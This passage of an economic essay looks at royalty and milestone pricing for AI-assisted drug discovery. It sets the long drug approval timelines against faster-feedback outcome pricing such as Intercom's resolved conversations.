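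A drug's approval is a clearer result than a resolved complaint. A regulator with no stake in the contract makes the decision and publishes it. The drug's sales are easy to count, and a list of covered compounds settles which drugs are credited to the AI.

The main problem with royalties is how long they take to arrive. OpenAI says a drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to get from target discovery to US approval. That delays both the income and the evidence of whether OpenAI set the right price. Intercom could see within weeks how many conversations its AI resolved, and adjust the price or improve the product. OpenAI would have to set its royalty rate on hundreds of drug projects before it knew how the first ones had turned out. By the time it knew, it would have replaced the model used to find those first drugs many times.

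A drug maker and OpenAI could avoid the delay by tying payment to an earlier result. For example, the drug maker might pay $2 million if an independent laboratory confirms within 18 months that a compound on OpenAI's list blocks the target at an agreed dose and passes agreed safety tests in cells. That would meet all four tests, and is essentially a milestone payment like those Recursion already collects. But OpenAI would keep the $2 million even if the drug later failed in phase 2.
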